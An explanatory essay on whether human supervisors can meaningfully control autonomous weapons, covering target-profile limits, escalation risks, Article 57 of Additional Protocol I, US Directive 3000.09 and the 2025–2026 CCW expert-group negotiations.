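How long a target remains lawful after a weapon is activated depends on the type of target. A warship or a tank is a military target by its nature and will remain one. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and a weapon programmed to detect trucks of that shape may find one carrying a fleeing family. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. Even then, the surroundings can change. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy can move a radar next to a school while a Harpy is already circling.

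Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. To claim such control, the commander must be confident that the battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. That confidence is easier to justify over open sea than in a battle where soldiers and machines on both sides react to one another.

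### Weapons that behave unpredictably

Machine learning can alter how a weapon works after activation, even if its surroundings stay the same, and drones in a swarm can produce behaviour that none of them would show alone. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such weapons, and concludes that the weapons would probably be unlawful. Predictability is a matter of degree, however, and SIPRI notes that engineers cannot foresee how any system will behave in every possible situation.

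Limits on how long a weapon can operate and how many times it can engage still work when its behavior is unpredictable. A swarm with ten minutes of battery life over an empty stretch of sea can do only limited harm, whatever it does. But these limits contain the weapon more than they control it, because the commander knows the worst that could happen without knowing what will happen.

### Limits that work for missiles may fail for people

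Unlike a missile, a person can surrender or otherwise change status within seconds, and the signs are often ambiguous. In one of the ICRC's examples, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one preparing to shoulder it. Canada, the United States and some other states take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. Protection from attack can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps that protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy temporarily loses it.

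The ICRC concludes that no general profile is likely to cover all the signs that a person is protected. Its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Davidovic disagrees that such weapons are wrong in themselves. An operator may decide to attack one person who is in enemy territory, wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. She sees no significant moral difference between that decision and setting a base's defences to engage anyone who meets the same description, provided the information is equally good.

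That condition is hard to meet. An operator watching a man with a launcher can see that he has dropped it, but whoever wrote the description had to foresee that he might and give the weapon a reliable way to detect it.

Landmines are an old example of weapons that people control by limits alone, since nobody can supervise them. Armed forces fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but SIPRI reports that these measures failed to protect civilians, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Mines are an extreme case because, without self-deactivation, they have no time limit, and their target profile is little more than the pressure of a footstep. A drone with a one-hour battery would have a time limit, but it would still have to distinguish fighters from civilians.

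### What a supervisor can still do

A supervisor may have two seconds to veto one engagement against a missile, but the conditions that made the limits sensible usually change more slowly, so the supervisor can watch those instead. Suppose that, in the third minute of the captain's ten-minute window, the supervisor hears by radio that two friendly jets will fly back through the sector in the seventh. That leaves four minutes to switch the gun to approval mode. The limits of human monitoring still apply, because the supervisor has to receive the news and see why it matters. Gettysburg's crew, for example, believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

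A supervisor can also end a series of engagements after the first mistake, which matters most if nobody has limited their number. When the ten minutes are over, someone has to decide whether to switch the gun on again. Unlike a failure to object, this is an active decision, but it can become routine. A captain who renewed the ten-minute limit throughout a six-hour watch would make the decision 36 times.

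SIPRI expects human supervision to remain necessary, but "not a panacea", and recommends more than one supervisor. It cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robots in military operations:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. The US Army plan that Singer described had two people for ten ground robots.

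According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in current use have a supervisor who can intervene, and most operate only where there are no civilians. Their record is therefore evidence for prior limits and supervision together, and provides little evidence of how limits would perform alone.

### The argument from military competition

A defender who delays at all may lose the fight. A missile flying at 1,700 metres per second, about five times the speed of sound, covers 27 kilometres in 16 seconds. Cowen and Williams, writing about defence against such hypersonic weapons, would keep operators actively involved except when there is almost no time.

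A human supervisor may also make a good weapon perform worse. Davidovic treats whether this happens as a question of fact. If a weapon works more safely without a human in the loop, safety cannot be the reason for keeping one. A weapon could be safer alone if its supervisor would block many valid engagements for each mistake prevented.

She adds that human control may be an illusion even when there is time for it. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators distrust correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. She imagines testers who hesitate whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. When the developers remove the misleading information, the testers agree with the machine more often and the results improve, but the same change could hide a real school bus.

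These are good arguments against relying on a veto in last-moment defence, but they are weaker against prior limits, because a limit the captain set an hour ago takes no time during the fight. Limits can weaken a defence, since an enemy who learns them can attack from another direction, wait until the permitted period ends or send slower drones. A force under attack will therefore want wider sectors and longer periods. The ICRC reports that armed forces are already widening the range of targets and situations in which they would use autonomous weapons.

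### Unintended escalation

Fast automated weapons can also start a fight that nobody wanted. Suppose two hostile navies have automatic defences switched on, and one side's weapon fires at a stray drone. The other side's weapon classifies the shot as an attack and fires back. If the two sides together fired one shot every two seconds, they would fire 30 in the first minute, probably before either government had heard about the drone. Each weapon could stay within its own limits on target, area and duration, because those limits don't account for how the other side's weapon reacts.

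A limit on the number of engagements would help. If each weapon had to stop after four, the exchange would end after eight shots and people would have to decide whether to resume it. But a navy that really was under attack would lose its defence at the same point.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that meaningful human control would guard against such runaway interactions by tying the pace of attacks to human reaction times. They exempt some defensive weapons from this limit, which is a significant gap because both weapons in the example are defensive. But they would still keep a supervisor for the exempted weapons. If the supervisor on one side began to respond at that side's first shot and took 6 seconds to stop the weapon, the weapon would fire only twice. To respond that early, the supervisor would have to suspect a mistake at once, when the evidence on the screen is that the enemy is shooting.

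States could also try to convince each other that their weapons will not attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses "active shields", which Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. These are weapons with built-in constraints on offensive use, such as a lock that prevents them from releasing their payload outside a set area. Existing locks on nuclear weapons suggest that such constraints are feasible for some weapons. The other side would still need to believe that nobody was building replacements without them.

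## What law and military policy require of a supervisor

Even when a captain has set careful limits on a gun, the law or the navy's own policy may require that the captain be able to stop it. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has long contained a duty to call off certain attacks. The United States has a written policy on supervised weapons, and states have spent three years at the United Nations drafting elements of a new agreement. A rule that the supervisor's veto must work in time is much more demanding than a rule that a veto must merely exist.

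### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. They must do the same if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty also applies to air defence, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in ...".

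On one view, a duty to stop an attack implies that someone must be able to stop it, so an armed force that launches a weapon nobody can call off has made the duty impossible to fulfil. Norway took a similar position in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a computer-generated transcript of talks in Geneva. Its delegate accepted that a judgement made before activation can sometimes be enough, but argued that the "constant care" Article 57 requires also means reassessing the attack as circumstances change.

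On the other view, the duty applies only to people who can stop the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". A gunner who learns that a shell already in the air will hit a school lacks that possibility, as does a supervisor with a quarter of a second left. The ICRC's study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, describes a similar duty, under which each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

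The British reading is consistent with the long history of lawful weapons that cannot be called back once fired. Taken alone, however, it would give armed forces a reason to build weapons that cannot be stopped, because a supervisor who could do less would have fewer legal duties. Other parts of Article 57 partly address this problem by requiring people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take all feasible precautions when they choose the weapon and the method.

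Suppose a commander can attack a parked lorry with either of two loitering munitions. One displays its target a minute before the dive and accepts an abort command, and the other does neither. If they are otherwise equally good, choosing the second does not seem to count as taking all feasible precautions. A tank crew facing a grenade has no such alternative, because the grenade arrives too quickly. The law therefore seems to demand more when the decision window is short by choice.

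Article 57 is less clear about what counts as a single attack. A supervisor who halts a weapon after the fourth of 20 engagements has suspended the attack, as the article requires, if the whole series is one attack. If each engagement is a separate attack, the supervisor was too late to stop four of them.

The words "becomes apparent" could also excuse some monitoring failures. A supervisor who believes a console that labels an airliner as a missile may not breach the duty to cancel, because the mistake has not become apparent to them. Whoever relied on that console to verify targets may have breached a different duty. The article doesn't specify to whom the mistake must be apparent, so it is also unclear whether the duty to cancel applies when the weapon's sensors record the evidence but nobody looks at it.

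The duty does not cover every situation supervisors face. Article 57(2) mainly protects civilians on land. A separate paragraph on fighting at sea or in the air requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, but does not specifically mention cancelling an attack. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol.

### US Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define an appropriate level, and it requires judgment rather than control, so the decision to activate a weapon could satisfy the directive in some cases.

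The directive is more specific about operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. The definition comes close to requiring a veto that works in time, but it sets the deadline by the level of damage rather than in seconds.

In the earlier example, a weapon starts an engagement every 2 seconds and its supervisor needs 6 seconds to stop it, so it engages four targets before it halts. If the targets are stray drones, the damage may be acceptable, and the weapon would then meet the definition. If they are friendly jets with two people in each, it surely doesn't. The same weapon and supervisor could therefore meet the definition over an empty sea but not near an airfield.

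The definition also covers what a weapon is designed to let its operators do, and a tired or overloaded crew may achieve less. It does not specify how often supervisors must succeed or who decides which level of damage is unacceptable. Other provisions address part of the monitoring problem by requiring clear procedures for switching functions on and off and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or seek an operator's input before continuing. This limit is set in advance and works even if nobody is watching.

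US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review if they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against time-critical or overwhelming attacks and don't select people as targets. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still need a legal review and realistic testing. For other autonomous weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

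This exemption is practical, because without it a committee would have to reconsider Phalanx every time a ship gets a new one. But a supervisor helps a weapon qualify for lighter review in the conditions that give the supervisor least time to act. The ban on selecting people as targets does not fully solve this, because an aircraft counts as an object even with people inside it. ARI's five-second minimum would add a fixed time to American law, but it also exempts the fastest defences.

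### A switch or a timer

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had until September 2026 to agree on elements of a possible new instrument. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised many times.

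The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures states should take to ensure it. One was to ensure that the weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner", have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both.

Because of the "or", a drone with no antenna that destroys itself after 30 minutes would satisfy the clause, although nobody could stop it before then. It would fail if the clause used only "and". The draft also did not specify what "timely" refers to. A command that halts a gun in 6 seconds is timely for a ten-minute period of automatic fire, but not for an engagement that lasts 5 seconds. Since the clause concerned deactivating the weapon, it did not require that anyone be able to stop a particular shot.

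The December draft also addressed the supervisor's attention. States were to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", and to provide understandable interfaces and training. None of these measures specified how many errors a supervisor should catch, so a state could comply with all of them and still have supervisors who missed most errors.

By July, paragraph 36 of a draft final report contained the measures. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the points to keep. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also urged states to keep the measures as detailed as they were. Both organisations wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but Human Rights Watch was willing to leave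 that to later negotiations.

### Whether people must be able to act during the attack

In the last week of talks, Ireland proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. Of the wording under discussion, this came closest to requiring an effective veto.

Singapore objected, citing air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. Its delegate said a human would probably be unable to intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore thus accepted much of the argument from speed, but concluded that the rule should change rather than the weapons. It also thought that constant human control contradicted the idea of autonomy.

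Norway replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that when the law calls for a judgement, people can apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This narrower demand does not remove Singapore's difficulty. Suppose a friendly jet enters a gun's sector two seconds before the gun fires, and the law requires someone to reconsider. Either someone can veto the shot within two seconds, or the commander should not have used the gun in automatic mode where jets might appear. Norway's rule would then restrict where people may use fast weapons, though the gun over open water with no traffic nearby could still comply.

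Pakistan, which supported Ireland, worried about a rival draft that allowed direct or indirect control "provided" that humans determine the attack will be lawful. A state could satisfy that rule by making the determination in good faith before launch, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander can be diligent and still be unable to stop the weapon.

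Israel was concerned that the same draft would require a human determination for each use of a weapon, which in its view IHL does not. It held that people could exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. Canada likewise held that people could exercise control before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

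The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It said the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, and that the listed measures are the minimum needed to do so. It pointed out that some measures used the word "can", meaning that a user must be able to take the step but need not always take it. On that reading, a requirement that people can deactivate a weapon means they must have a working way to do so, but nobody has to be standing by to use it.

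The chair's suggested text for that week dropped the December draft's mention of limits on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. Such limits matter when a veto comes late. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked for the mention to be restored. Norway described a weapon that needs fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements.

States that prefer control before activation need weapons whose behaviour they can foresee. Pakistan argued in the United Nations debate that nobody can judge an attack by its anticipated effects unless the system is predictable and behaves consistently. Russia had said earlier in the debate that terms such as "predictability" and "explainability" were unclear and that agreeing to them without clarification would be a problem. The United States objected to a separate ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, because it thought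 existing prohibitions already covered them. Both objections may be sound as legal drafting. But if supervisors are not required to have a working veto, the provisions on predictability and effects would have to provide the control that a veto would.

### Whether a supervised weapon counts as autonomous

The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 makes it difficult for a government to avoid new rules by giving each weapon a veto button and calling it human-controlled. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's paragraph 25, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

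A weapon that fires by default fits this description, because a supervisor who watches and does nothing has not intervened. It would still fit if the supervisor vetoed every engagement, because the description depends on what the weapon is capable of doing. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

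Supervised defences therefore appear to fall within the characterization even though their purpose is to stop missiles. A Phalanx can kill people if it fires at an aircraft. The same reasoning would cover a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, since the battery also has an automatic mode. A weapon that cannot fire without an operator's approval would fall outside the characterization.

An exclusion covers weapons aimed at targets that people have picked out. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people set only a class of targets and the system selects which objects to engage, the exclusion does not apply. The ten-minute gun would therefore count as autonomous because it fires at any fast object in its sector, while missiles that divide a chosen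 line of tanks among themselves probably would not.

States also argued about timing. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation opposed a version of the exclusion that referred to "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. It held that people make the critical judgement when they choose the target. That is true of a warship, but less so of a lorry, which may be carrying civilians by the time the drone attacks.

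Sari sees a further problem with networks, in which sensors, computers and weapons may combine differently from one engagement to the next. People therefore cannot always tell beforehand which components make up the autonomous weapon. This also complicates supervision, because a person with a veto over one launcher may be unable to see or check how a distant sensor selected the target.

### What states agreed in September

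The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a draft report from 7 July and a revision circulated on 3 September, a day before the session ended. In that revision, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. According to the UN transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

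In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair presented a report on the subject. He described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and measures for exercising them. People must also be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. States may build on the report's elements, but it does not bind them as a treaty would.

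The word order in "control and human judgment" was a compromise. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Pakistan feared that an unqualified "control" could include a machine controlling itself. The United Kingdom preferred the new order because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that make an attack lawful. The difference could matter greatly for a supervisor, because if an automatic cut-off counts as control, a state can say that people supplied the judgement before activation and the machine supplied the control afterwards, even if no human had a veto.

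The United States had opposed the older phrase in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It said that the phrase was a new term, that IHL does not require it, and that states understood such terms differently. It wanted the group to set out existing duties and specific measures to fulfill them.

Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its own understanding of the text. It said the references to control and human judgement did not create legal standards beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that weapons could perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission limits that a human had authorised.

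Turkey's statement does not rule out a supervisor who can stop a weapon when something goes wrong, because such a supervisor does not exercise constant direct control. Norway and Pakistan had both accepted that the text should not require constant direct control. The real disagreement is about whether people must keep the power to intervene, and Turkey's statement does not say that they may give it up. But Turkey also holds that the text adds nothing to existing law, and together these positions give it a strong basis for denying that the report obliges it to provide a working veto.

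Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with international humanitarian law, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods. Under that approach, one state could require a supervisor with time to act, while another could accept a signature before launch.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress. It still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and called on states to begin negotiations at the convention's Review Conference in November.

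### The November Review Conference

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the convention works by consensus and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The legal news service Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing IHL governs the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

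Delegates instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. They will draft it before deciding whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

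Not all supporters of that standard define it by a person's power to veto an attack. In the September talks, Stop Killer Robots said the standard's core components include requirements that users understand how a system works and sufficiently limit its operation and effects. A binding treaty based on those two components would still have to state whether a person must be able to stop an attack, and how soon. As long as the group decides by consensus, any member can keep such a requirement out of the text.
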